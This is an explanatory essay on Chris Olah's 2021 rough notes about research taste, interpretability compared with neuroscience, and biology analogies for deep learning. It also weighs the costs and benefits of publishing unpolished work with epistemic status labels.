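# Chris Olah's rough notes: publishing unpolished research ideas with a stated epistemic status

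## What are Chris Olah's rough notes?

Chris Olah's rough notes are short texts about research that he posted on his personal website in 2021, deliberately skipping the long revision he usually gives his writing. Olah works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, and built his reputation on unusually clear explanations of them. At least two of the notes open with a warning that he might not stand by the content on further thought.

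By his own account, Olah worked at Google Brain, led interpretability research at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, an AI company focused on the safety of large models. He also co-founded *Distill*, a journal devoted to explaining scientific ideas well. He has no university degree. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he said much of his early contribution to machine learning came from illustrating complicated ideas. He said he wasn't exceptional at drawing or at machine learning, but for a while was plausibly the best in the world at combining them. He also described an interest in open-notebook science, where researchers publish their work while they are still doing it. The two practices conflict, because careful illustrations take a long time and delay publication.

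Three texts from 2021 show the range of what he posted. *Research Taste Exercises*, dated 9 January, gives advice on learning to choose good problems. Olah argues that properly testing a research idea often takes months, so researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their choices each year. His exercises provide much more feedback, though of lower quality. One is to list ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements. Another is to watch what happens when somebody else publishes an idea you had, which is uncomfortable but takes no extra work. He also describes three ways of going wrong: clinging to one research direction, searching for the perfect problem before starting work, and working among people who don't share your interests.

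Much of the page consists of suggestions that other researchers sent Olah on Twitter, some of which contradict him. Christian Szegedy wrote that most of his own research errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected. Olah replied that there was a lot of truth in this but warned readers about survivorship bias (we hear from the rebels who succeeded). The note includes both Szegedy's comment and the advice to have a mentor grade your ideas, without reconciling them as a tutorial presumably would have to.

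### Neurons, weights, features and circuits

The other two texts are about neural networks, and they take some vocabulary for granted. A network that recognises images takes in the brightness values of the pixels and passes them through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the layer before by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Leaving out a constant term:

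output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the earlier neurons' outputs and the w's are the weights. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training adjusts the weights little by little, without anyone picking them by hand, until the network does its task well. The engineers then have a working system but don't know how it works.

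In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying neural networks through features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. Often a single neuron represents a feature, but sometimes it takes a weighted combination of several neurons in a layer, which they call a direction. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them.

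Olah and colleagues' simplest example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Some of its neurons respond to curves and get their main input from simpler curve detectors one layer earlier. When Olah and colleagues plotted the weights between an early detector and a later one of the same orientation, the positive weights formed a curve. At each point along that curve, an early detector with a matching orientation excites the later neuron, and one with the opposite orientation inhibits it. A person can therefore see from the weights how the network detects a curve. In a larger circuit for detecting dog heads, one chain of neurons responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right. The two chains inhibit each other, then meet in neurons that respond to both directions.

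### Why a network is easier to study than a brain

On 12 March 2021 Olah posted *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He begins by admitting that he doesn't know much about neuroscience, and then lists six reasons why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's:

1. Researchers can record how every neuron responds to as many inputs as they like. The recordings contain no noise, and the same neurons are still there, unchanged, if somebody needs to go back.
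2. They have all the connections and all the weights. Neuroscientists are still working to map which neurons in a brain connect, and the map alone won't show how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits.
3. Many artificial neurons share one set of weights, a technique called weight-tying. That leaves far fewer distinct neurons to study, about a thousand in the early layers of InceptionV1 by Olah's count.
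4. They can construct an input from scratch to learn what makes a neuron fire.
5. They can switch neurons off, force them on, or rewrite single weights. Olah cites an experiment in which Bau and colleagues switched off neurons and so removed trees and windows from generated images, and another in which Hilton and colleagues blinded a game-playing system to one particular enemy without damaging its other skills.
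6. Everybody can study the same network. A neuroscientist loses a neuron when the probe comes out or the animal dies, whereas Olah and his collaborators all know unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 as a car detector.

He adds a bonus: no animal suffers in the experiments. (In a parenthesis he says it is worth asking whether artificial networks might themselves deserve moral consideration at some point.)

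Most of this is about access and is hard to dispute, but in discussing inputs constructed from scratch, Olah makes a claim about what a researcher may infer. A neuron that fires at photographs of dogs may detect dog heads, or only an ear, fur that parts in a certain way, or something else that tends to appear in the same photographs. More photographs won't necessarily help, since these things keep occurring together. The researcher also can't simply test two hypotheses against each other, because nobody has a full list of the things a neuron might be detecting.

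The method for getting round this goes by the name of feature visualization. It relies on the fact that, for any image, one can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would alter the neuron's output. The researcher starts with an image x of random noise, makes that calculation, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the output a, and repeats:

new x = x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. After many rounds a picture emerges. The noise contained no dog, so anything dog-like in the picture is there because adding it made the neuron fire more. Olah concludes that if a complete head appears, with eyes and ears in the right places, the neuron must be detecting a whole dog head. If only an eye appears, the neuron is probably responding to eyes. If the neuron had been responding to a watermark in the photographs, the watermark would appear in the picture.

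Olah attaches one caveat, in brackets, about "regularization", and refers the reader to a section of *Feature Visualization* (2017), a *Distill* tutorial that he helped write. The caveat matters more than the brackets suggest, because without regularization the procedure mostly produces fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly but looks like nothing in any photograph. To get a readable picture, researchers have to regularize, which means constraining what kind of image the procedure may produce. They can penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, though this also suppresses genuine edges. They can jitter, rotate and rescale the image between steps, so that only robust patterns last. They can also use a second model, trained on real images, to keep the result natural. This last option gives the most lifelike pictures, but makes it unclear what came from the neuron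 and what came from the second model. Olah's rule that everything in the picture caused the neuron to fire is therefore safest when applied to the least readable pictures.

The short note also leaves out a problem that the tutorial covers. For one neuron, the basic procedure gave an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When the researchers generated several images that excited the same neuron but differed from one another, some had no eyes. The neuron responded mainly to the texture of fur, and a spoon of roughly the right colour and texture also excited it. Anyone who had applied the note's rule to the first image would have misunderstood this neuron. Olah knew about such cases, because he had published this one more than three years before the note.

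### Borrowing from biology

The second note on networks, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), followed on 2 October. Olah wrote it because he thinks analogies with physics, which are more popular in the field, encourage researchers to look at the big picture, while analogies with biology lead them to examine the details inside a network. He offers nine analogies and ends with a pattern that he feels should have a biological counterpart, though he can't decide which. He describes himself as a layman in biology who relies on popular books about evolution. He had doubted that artificial networks resembled brains more than superficially, but changed his mind because his own investigations kept turning up things that neuroscientists had already found.

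In one comparison, Olah likens weight-tying to body segments. A centipede's body repeats one plan many times, which presumably lets DNA encode a complicated body compactly. Weight-tying similarly reduces how much a network has to learn. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images when Olah was writing, copies of a neuron with identical weights cover every position in the picture, so the network needs to learn an edge detector only once. The comparison breaks down because evolution arrived at segments by itself, whereas human engineers typically design the more complex weight-tying schemes. Olah thinks transformers, the design behind modern language models, narrow this difference because they learn much of the structure that a convolutional design fixes in advance.

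Olah says much less about the analogy between neurons and genes. Biologists call it pleiotropy when a gene has several unrelated effects, and interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In the note, Olah defines both terms and says that one might possibly hold lessons for the other, but he doesn't say what the lessons would be or where the likeness ends. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues had already suggested that polysemantic neurons form because the network packs more features into a limited number of neurons, and that this works when the features rarely occur together, as with cars and dogs. The analogy seems useful only if it leads to asking whether something similar is true of genes, which Olah doesn't do in the note.

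Olah develops the comparison with convergent evolution further. Dolphins and bats evolved echolocation independently, and Olah writes that similar features and circuits likewise form repeatedly in separately trained networks, which he and his collaborators call universality. He notes that the famous biological cases are shared abilities, like flight, but a feature is internal, so a closer match would be two species that both come to use the same chemical. For circuits, he thinks the match would have to be even closer, with the same mutation arising twice.

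He states the universality rather flatly. A year and a half earlier, in *Zoom In*, he and his co-authors had called their evidence for it anecdotal, because it came from a couple of simple visual features seen in several image networks. The note cites further papers, including newer ones, so the extra confidence may have been justified. But someone who reads only the note can't tell how far the evidence extends beyond those simple features.

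### How the notes differ from the essays

Olah keeps this material somewhat apart from his finished work. The January and October notes have web addresses in a separate "notes" section of his site. The October note also has the tag "[rough note]" in its title, while the January note gives the same warning only in its opening. A stored copy of the site's home page lists his essays and *Distill* articles by subject but includes none of the three texts. A visitor would have needed a link from elsewhere, such as the one 80,000 Hours gave to the notes on research taste.

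*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* is harder to classify. A copy on another website, cur.at, has no tag or warning, but Olah may have put one on the original. He calls it an essay in the text, but he uses the same word in the October note, which he labeled as rough.

The October note is clearly less formal than the earlier *Zoom In*. *Zoom In* has six named authors, a DOI, illustrations, a glossary and a numbered bibliography. It also lists who did which part of the research and thanks dozens of people. Olah had tried out its ideas in a keynote talk and at several research institutes before publishing them. In the note, he gives references as names and years in brackets and keeps his thanks to two sentences. He misspells the title of Richard Dawkins's *The Ancestor's Tale* as *The Ancestor's Tail*, and he puts a question mark after the name of one network because he isn't sure which one he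 looked at.

Olah and colleagues call the three central claims of *Zoom In* speculative too. They defend making such claims with the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two are still familiar in cell theory, and the third was badly wrong. The essay gives seven separate arguments for its claim that certain neurons detect curves, including a test in which the researchers set the weights of a curve detector by hand and got much the same behaviour. The October note doesn't support any of its analogies nearly as thoroughly.

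## When is it worth publishing a note without polishing it?

In the October note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah says he sometimes skips polishing because it takes a lot of time and he can share more without it. This is slightly surprising, because four years earlier he had argued that researchers explain their work far too poorly. In *Research Debt* (2017), Olah and Shan Carter compared learning a field to climbing a mountain, and wrote that the climb could be much easier if people built better paths. They called the missing explanations research debt, after the technical debt that programmers build up by writing code in a hurry. An author who explains an idea badly saves some effort once, but every reader then has to work harder to understand it.

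Olah and Carter thought that young ideas naturally go through a stage of research debt, as prototypes do in engineering, and that the harm comes when researchers put an idea in a paper at that stage and then abandon it. They also remarked that some people have a much better developed version of an idea than any that is public, often because journals don't publish that kind of work. Posting a rough write-up of that version would reduce the debt a little, even if readers had to work to understand it.

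They also wrote that if we can't explain an idea well, we often don't understand it as well as we could, and that good explaining tends to transform the idea. If so, an author who skips the polishing also skips a test of understanding. But they added that this refinement can take as much effort as the original discovery, which is a lot of work for an idea that may turn out to be worthless.

### The break-even point

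In a footnote, Olah and Carter put the trade-off into a formula:

total effort = a + bN

Here a is the effort the author puts into explaining, b is the effort each reader needs to understand, and N is the number of readers. They use it to show that explaining well matters more as the audience grows. They don't work out when polishing stops being worthwhile, but that follows easily. Suppose polishing takes the author h extra hours and saves each reader s hours. Total effort then falls if

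h < sN

so polishing has to save each reader at least h/N hours.

A realistic value for h comes from Distill's editorial team (2021), in *Distill Hiatus*, who reported that they had spent 50 hours or more improving some of the journal's early articles. (That was on top of the authors' own work, so the full cost of polishing was higher.) With h = 50, the break-even points are:

| Readers | Time that polishing must save each reader |
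|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.8 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3 minutes |
| 200 | 15 minutes |

The table is an illustration, and neither Olah nor Distill has published such a calculation. The first row is plausible, though. *Research Debt* says Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers. Fixing one confusing sentence probably saves each reader who would have reread it at least 1.8 seconds, so by this estimate Olah should polish nearly everything.

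By contrast, the fifteen minutes in the last row is probably longer than most people need to read the whole October note, so polishing couldn't save that much unless the rough version left readers puzzling over it for a while afterwards. A rough note also probably has far fewer readers than Olah's tutorials, which presumably attract 100,000 people partly because they are so clear. This means N isn't fixed in advance either, but rises with a.

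### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares two versions of a text that both get published. Often the author never finds the 50 hours to polish a note, so readers would not get the idea at all unless the rough version were published. Publishing it can then easily be worthwhile, even if it is somewhat laborious to read and a polished essay would have been better.

Time spent polishing could also go into writing more notes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a note takes five hours to write and another fifty to polish. The author could write eleven rough notes in the time one polished essay takes, but that would give readers more to get through. Olah and Carter considered a group of researchers who all try to follow one another's work. Each writes one explanation and reads everyone else's, so each person's reading grows with the group. Eventually there is too much to read, and people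 move into narrower specialities. If everyone published eleven notes instead of one essay, the group would reach that point sooner, unless readers felt free to ignore most of the notes.

Errors are missing too. Let v be what a correct note is worth to a reader, p the chance that it is wrong in some way that matters, and c the cost to a reader who believes it, all in hours. A rough extension of the formula would then be:

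net benefit = N × [(1 − p)v − b − pc] − a

If the expression in square brackets is negative, a larger audience makes things worse. This is a reason to check a widely read text more carefully, which is different from polishing it. The misspelled book title in the October note does readers almost no harm. But the simple rule for reading feature visualizations in the March note could lead a student to trust the first picture of a dog's head and lose weeks building on it.

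A rough note makes most sense when the idea interests a few hundred specialists, who can judge it for themselves, and the author wouldn't otherwise write it up. Polish matters more in an introduction for students, because many people will read it, few of them can spot the mistakes, and saving each reader a little effort saves a lot in total.

### Distill closes its doors

On 2 July 2021, between the March and October notes, Distill announced that it would go on hiatus for at least a year. Olah was one of four people who drafted the statement. The editors no longer believed, as they had when they founded the journal, that explanations and interactive articles would flourish once a real journal published them. They thought more open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones remained unconvinced. The main obstacle was the effort of making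 such an article and the unusual mix of scientific and design skill it required.

The effort had also worn out the editors, who were volunteers with regular jobs. Improving someone else's article could take as much work as writing a short one of their own. They wanted to mentor authors but also had to reject some of them. When editors published in the journal themselves, critics took it as a sign of corruption.

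They concluded that most authors should publish their own work, because it is fast and colleagues who are asked for comments often give quicker and more useful ones than a journal would. They granted that journal review can filter out bad papers and protect against misinformation, but wrote that for every paper where errors would endanger the public, there are thousands read only by the handful of researchers who would review them. This resembles the 200-reader row of the table, where an elaborate process before publication saves little because the audience is so small and expert.

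All of this supports publishing without a journal, but not quite publishing without polish. The editors had in mind finished articles on websites of their own, and they preferred to stop the journal rather than lower its editing standards. The announcement can't have started Olah's habit, since the January and March texts came first, and he doesn't mention it in the October note. But the announcement shows that he had recently helped write several pages about how demanding polishing is.

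### Features that split

According to *Research Debt*, what matters is what happens to an idea after its early stage. Three ideas from the notes have enough later history to check what happened to them.

At the end of the October note, Olah describes a pattern he couldn't match to anything in biology. Every vision network he had studied contained high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond where a finely textured area meets a smooth one. Some of the largest networks seemed to have several more specialised versions, such as one for high against medium frequencies and another for medium against low. He considered several comparisons, but none seemed exactly right to him: a family tree of species, larger ecosystems with more niches, and the duplication of a whole genome, after which one copy of each gene is free to change.

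Two years later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, described something they called feature splitting. They studied a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons, many of them polysemantic. They wanted to break the layer's activity down into features that each meant one thing:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of 512 neuron outputs, each d is the direction for one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. To find the directions, the researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct x while keeping most of the f's at zero. They choose how many features it can use, and the full set is called a dictionary.

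A dictionary of 512 features contained one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 features contained three, and one of 16,384 contained many more. Of the three, one fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on base64 that encoded readable text. The researchers didn't understand the third until they noticed that it responded strongly to a piece of base64 that decodes to six spaces.

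This result resembles the one in the October note, but the experiments varied different things. Olah compared small networks with large ones, while Bricken and colleagues kept the same language model and enlarged the dictionary, so their extra features are mainly evidence about the resolution of their method. The two findings could still be connected. Perhaps a small vision network already represents the finer distinctions, mixed together across its neurons, and a larger network has room to give each its own neuron. Testing that would require training dictionaries on vision networks of several sizes.

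The later work also counts against Olah's comparison to a family tree. When Bricken and colleagues traced features about mathematics and physics from smaller dictionaries to larger ones, some features merged as well as split, which doesn't happen on a simple family tree. They suspect that there are many very specific true features, and that a small dictionary blurs neighbouring ones together. But they say their method may favour specific features too much, because it rewards having few features active at once. A single feature for "the" in physics writing does this better than separate features for "the" and for physics. Excessive splitting is also a practical problem. In GPT-2 Small, an older language model, features that should simply be on or off sometimes break into many smaller ones that are harder to interpret.

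### Sudden jumps in ability

The October note also discusses language models, whose overall performance improves smoothly as they get larger. Olah noted that particular abilities, such as basic arithmetic at about 10 billion parameters, seem to arrive suddenly. He found it tempting to think that the model had changed its internal strategy. Two circuits might compete during training, and once the better one could do the task, training would stop reinforcing the other, freeing its neurons for other uses.

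Researchers have since found internal changes of roughly this kind, mostly by watching one model train. An induction head is a part of a language model that looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts whatever followed it then. In 2022 Catherine Olsson, Olah and others reported that these heads form abruptly, just as the model becomes much better at learning from the text it is given. They argued that induction heads explain most of that ability. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a review of what neuroscience can offer the field, points out that this doesn't explain why the heads accumulate during training, and that other mechanisms can do the same work. So a jump in ability did come with a new circuit, but there was no competing strategy that the circuit displaced.

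Grokking fits Olah's guess better. A small network is trained on a task such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division. It soon memorises every training example but fails on new ones. Much later, it rather suddenly starts getting new ones right as well. Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed such a network in 2023 and found that it had learned a general method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as a Fourier transform strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. The method had developed gradually while the memorised answers still dominated, and the late jump came as the network lost those answers.

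Bricken and colleagues mention a related result from a toy model, which memorised small datasets but learned general features from large ones, with a sharp transition in between. But these systems are much simpler than the one Olah was wondering about, and the variable is the length of training or the amount of data rather than the size of the model.

There may also be less to explain than he thought. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model scores a point only if it gets five digits right, and it has an independent chance q of getting each one right. Its chance of scoring is then q⁵. If q climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 as models grow, the score rises from 3% to 59%, mostly near the end, so the graph shows a jump even though the models improved gradually.

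This weakens the argument in the October note, because Olah inferred an internal change from test scores alone. It doesn't refute him, since grokking shows that two strategies can coexist in a network while one takes over. To settle the question for arithmetic, somebody would have to look inside models just below and just above the apparent threshold and compare how they do the sums.

### A thousand neurons

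The third idea starts from the number of neurons. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah counted about a thousand distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, compared with about 150 million in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex. He wrote that researchers could therefore "just literally study every single neuron". He and five collaborators had already published an overview of those early layers the year before.

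The number is fine, but it is a count of neurons, and researchers have since found that neurons are often the wrong thing to count. In the layer Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The likely cause is superposition, where a network packs many features into fewer neurons, as *Zoom In* had already suggested. In their largest experiments, they extracted 131,072 features from the layer's 512 neurons, or 256 per neuron, so someone who had carefully studied every neuron would still have missed most of what the layer does.

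The features also seem to be better units. When Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start and looked for the closest match to each feature, the median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They don't claim to have found every feature, and they consider it an open problem how much of a model such features explain. Sharkey and colleagues conclude more broadly that networks don't naturally divide into neurons. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, aren't natural units either.

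Olah knew about polysemantic neurons in March 2021, but he doesn't mention them when he does his count. The omission matters more for someone applying the same reasoning to a language model than it does for early vision, where he had a thousand neurons and a fairly good idea of what many of them did.

It is less clear whether superposition also spoils the comparison with brains. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that artificial networks may be more tangled than brains, which would turn part of Olah's advantage into a disadvantage. But Ba, Matias and Tolooshams (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that biological neurons typically encode several concepts too, and they use a kind of sparse autoencoder to separate them. If both systems have the problem, the comparison depends on who has better tools for solving it, and there Olah's other advantages have held up well. Bricken and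 colleagues trained their autoencoder on 8 billion recordings of the layer's activity, which no neuroscientist could hope to collect from a brain. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, which introduced their paper to a wider audience, lists much the same advantages as the March note and then explains why single neurons were disappointing.

### Did the notes make a difference?

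At least two of these ideas led to later research, but that doesn't mean publishing the notes helped. Olah was one of three people who analysed feature splitting for *Towards Monosemanticity*, and he helped draft the paper. He also co-authored the work on induction heads. He could have brought his ideas from 2021 to both projects without publishing the notes. *Towards Monosemanticity* does mention high-low frequency detectors shortly after the base64 features, but as another example of a surprising discovery.

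Citations by other people are better evidence, and the March note has at least two. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* recommends it as "a useful informal write-up" of how much easier it is to observe and alter an artificial network than a brain. That paper cites the note with "rough note" in the title, which suggests that Olah's original page had the tag, although the copy on cur.at doesn't. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of individual neurons in language models, cites the note without the tag when answering readers who doubt that anyone can fully understand a large network. It argues that researchers can quickly and cheaply run any experiment they like on a network and measure everything.

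Both papers cite the note for its claims about access, which are its safest part. It was already known that artificial networks are easy to experiment on, but Olah had put the reasons in one place, and citing him was quicker than listing them again. A few web searches turn up no paper that cites the October note, though a proper citation index might. Readers may also have used it in conversations or in choosing what to work on, which citations wouldn't show.

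## What does an epistemic status label tell readers, and does it work?

An epistemic status label is an author's statement of how confident they are in a text or a claim, often with the reason. Olah's October note on biology has labels in the title, at the top of the page, at the start of one section and in the middle of a sentence, and readers learn something different from each.

The "[rough note]" tag in the title is the only label people can see before they open the page. They learn from it what kind of text to expect, but not which parts might be wrong. Its position matters because many people read only the title. *PRISMA for Abstracts* (2013), a guideline for summarising medical reviews, reports that most people who search PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, look only at titles, and that only half of searches lead to a click.

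Olah opens the note by warning that he might not stand by it and that it is probably less carefully considered than his usual articles. So readers know that he hasn't done his usual checking, and that it would be unfair to quote the note as his settled view. But the comparison only helps people who know his usual articles.

Olah opens the section on evolution by saying that he is a lay person in biology and may have misunderstood something. Readers then know what kind of mistake to look for and why he might have made it. He is presumably just as much a layman in the earlier sections, where he discusses genes and body segments, but readers who jump straight to those won't see the remark.

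Olah inserts the last label, "(low confidence)", into a single claim. He thinks that early in training many neurons sometimes begin to detect similar things, until one does it best and the others shift to different tasks. The claim is in the section on evolution but is about neural networks, his speciality, so without the label readers would have had good reason to trust it. He doesn't explain why his confidence is low, so readers can't tell whether he saw this happen once, heard about it from a colleague or guessed.

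Labelling one claim also affects how people read the others. In the next paragraph Olah attaches no label to his similar idea about competing circuits. Perhaps he was more confident about circuits, or didn't think to repeat the label. Elsewhere he calls the link between artificial and biological networks "a very deep connection", which sounds like a firm belief, but the opening warning applies to that claim too.

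The note also lists three caveats. The caveat that the selection favours research Olah took part in is new and useful. The other two repeat that the note is speculative and rough, and he calls most of the analogies speculative again at the end, by which point the repetition adds very little. A later text of his, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), has a much shorter label, "an informal note on some intuitions". From those six words, readers learn what kind of text it is and what it is based on, without any suggestion that he might disown it.

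### Where the labels come from

Researchers asked one another for unpolished notes long before blogs. In April 1969, a handful of people at three American institutions were planning software for the computer network that later grew into the internet. Crocker (1969), in *Documentation Conventions*, set the rules for their notes, which should be "timely rather than polished". Members could send in a philosophical position without examples or a question without an attempted answer, and a note could be as short as one sentence.

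Crocker gave two reasons. People tend to treat anything written down as authoritative, and he wanted them to discuss ideas that weren't authoritative. They also hesitate to publish unpolished work, and he hoped to reduce that hesitation. The Network Working Group's *Documentation conventions* (1969) revised the rules that July and kept the sentence about timeliness.

Each note carried the heading "Request for Comments" and a number, and authors didn't have to say how confident they were. A label shared by a whole series works as long as everything in the series is tentative. The internet's technical standards later came out under the same heading, so it no longer shows whether a document is a passing thought or a specification that engineers are expected to follow.

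Bloggers began using labels to solve a different problem. In *Epistemic State*, muflax (2011) explained that he didn't want to delete old texts after changing his mind, but didn't want people to think he still endorsed them. So he marked each page according to whether he still believed it, partly believed it or had never believed it. Such a label describes what the author thinks now, so he has to keep it up to date. Olah's warning is a forecast he made when he posted the note, and someone who reads it years later can't tell from it whether he changed his mind.

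The pseudonymous essayist Gwern adopted the idea and made it more systematic. His page *About This Website* describes a "status" tag, which shows how complete the work is, from a pile of notes to a finished page, and a separate "confidence" tag, which shows how likely he thinks its main ideas are to be right, on an eight-step scale from "certain" to "impossible". A finished page can therefore be tagged "unlikely", and Gwern remarks that an interesting idea may be worth writing about even if it is very wrong.

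Olah's word "rough" doesn't separate how polished a piece is from how likely it is to be true. *Zoom In* is polished but speculative, while the March note on neuroscience is much less polished and mostly hard to dispute. Under Gwern's system, the essay would be "finished" and perhaps "possible", and the note would be "draft" and "highly likely". A reader who assumed that rough means doubtful would trust the essay too much and the note too little.

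The phrase "epistemic status" spread through Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex and LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well. A commenter called quanticle describes how its use changed in the comments on *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status* (2018), a proposal by the LessWrong user Raemon. By quanticle's account, Alexander replaced Gwern's fixed words with a line of free text, and used it mainly as a disclaimer on wildly speculative posts. Other writers then used the line to show how witty they were. Quanticle had got into the habit of ignoring it.

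Raemon proposed a menu with a few options, probably "exploratory", "my best guess" and "authoritative", plus optional free text. One commenter complained that fixed options lose nuance. Quanticle answered that this is worse for the writer but better for the reader, who can then compare and filter posts. Olah's title tag offers a little of this benefit because it is the same short phrase each time, whereas readers have to interpret two paragraphs to compare his opening warning with another author's.

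Raemon had earlier suggested, in *Epistemic Effort* (2016), that authors instead state what they had done to check an idea. This could range from idle thought, to five minutes of seriously looking for flaws, to a literature review or a randomised trial. Raemon labelled the post itself with five minutes of serious thought and 45 minutes of writing. A label like "I thought about it for five minutes" is harder to misunderstand than words like "likely". A commenter said that intelligence analysts who had discussed such words at length still gave very different probabilities when asked what they meant by them.

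But effort is a poor measure of quality. Another commenter said that five minutes' thought about economics by Robin Hanson, an economist, may be worth more than five hours' research by an average student. Someone else said that a person can put enormous effort into an idea without testing it. Olah's opening warning has the same weakness, because it mostly describes effort. He may have spent little time on the note itself, but he had spent years studying the insides of neural networks.

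Muehlhauser (2017) wrote guidance on this for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He wanted readers to be able to work out how far an analysis should change their minds, so he says authors need to state both how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it, such as a careful reading of the studies, a quick skim, an expert's opinion or a vague impression. One of his examples is a sentence that begins "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", which he says would rarely appear in a scientific paper.

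He also shows how to make a vague claim checkable. In a report on insomnia, he wrote that he had found about 70 reviews and thought the list was fairly complete. In a footnote, he gave a 70% probability that he had missed fewer than five, and specified the publication date and minimum number of trials a review needed to count.

### Do readers take any notice?

All of these proposals assume that a label changes what readers believe. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014) tested a similar assumption in a randomised trial, *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*. They took 30 abstracts of medical reviews that favoured a treatment and made two versions of each, one with up to two extra sentences on the weaknesses of the evidence, such as small samples or a lack of blinding, and one without. They then gave one abstract each to 300 clinicians who had published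 clinical trials.

Readers rated their confidence in the results from 0 to 10. The average was 4.4 with the limitations and 4.6 without. The difference of 0.2 points is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.4. Yavchitz and colleagues designed the trial to detect a drop of one point, so they can fairly say that the extra sentences had no large effect, though a small one remains possible.

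This is discouraging for labels, but it may not apply directly to Olah's notes. The clinicians were already sceptical, since they gave even the unlabelled abstracts less than 5 out of 10. They could also often see the problems for themselves. One abstract reported results from 286 patients in four trials, so an experienced reader hardly needed to be told the samples were small. Olah gives no data on competing neurons, so readers have little besides the words "low confidence" to go on, and the label might make more difference.

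The trial also left out two ways a label could matter. Participants had to read the abstract they were given, so the trial couldn't show whether a warning leads busy people to skip a text, which is part of the title tag's purpose. Yavchitz and colleagues removed author and journal names, so it also couldn't show how a label affects readers who know the author, as Olah's do. Many of them probably expect a new text of his to be good.

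Yavchitz and colleagues caution that their readers were experts and that other people may respond differently. This limitation matters less than usual for rough notes, because an interpretability researcher reading Olah can judge the content, much like a clinician reading about a treatment. Students can't, so they have more to gain from a warning, but this trial doesn't show whether they would pay attention to one. It would be just as risky to assume that a warning that works on the general public also works on researchers.

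A label could even make readers less careful. The journalist Ezra Klein suggested on the 80,000 Hours podcast, with Scott Alexander as his example, that when a writer puts "epistemic status, 60%" above thousands of words of forceful argument, readers may conclude that the writer is unusually rational and believe all of it. In the trial, the clinicians rated the reviews with stated limitations 0.4 points higher for rigour. This is a weak hint of such an effect, but the confidence interval includes zero, so the difference could easily be chance.

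There is better reason to think that labels affect writers. In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* (2018), the blogger Devon Zuegel describes leaving an essay about Singapore in a folder for years because she could argue the opposite equally well. She was happy to explain the idea to a friend, doubts included, and then realised that a blog post could include them too. This is only one person's account, but it describes the same hesitation that Crocker hoped to overcome in 1969. Labels may be worthwhile even if all they do is get such texts published, provided that readers don't believe too much of what they read.

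### Four objections

A blanket warning like Olah's applies equally to strong and weak claims, such as the standard definition of weight-tying and his guess about competing neurons. Readers who take it literally will doubt things they have no reason to doubt, and the rest will probably learn to skip it. Labeling each claim separately would fix this, but it would take time, which the format was meant to save. Muehlhauser's compromise is to label only the most important claims. Olah does a little of this with "low confidence", and could have done more by marking the two or three analogies he believed most firmly.

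Labels can also shield an author from criticism, because he can answer a refutation by saying he never promised to stand by the note. In *Belief*, a page on his website, Issa Rice responds to a related complaint, that labels are a licence for sloppy writing. He argues that many authors wouldn't publish these texts at all without labels, and that poor articles occasionally contain valuable insights. That justifies publishing the texts, but their claims are still just as open to criticism. A warning can reasonably excuse clumsy sentences and missing references, but not leaving out a counterexample the author already knows, as Olah did with the fur neuron in the March note.

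Readers may also believe Olah whatever label he uses, because they trust his polished essays. In the comments on *Epistemic Effort*, Raemon replied to the Hanson example that readers who know an author's record can take it into account, and that it still helps them to know how long the author thought about something. This seems right, and Olah's guess about neurons probably is better than most people's. But his reputation rests partly on work that he checked far more thoroughly than the note, and it is little evidence of his grasp of evolution. The lay-person remark is useful because it identifies a subject where readers shouldn't rely on his reputation.

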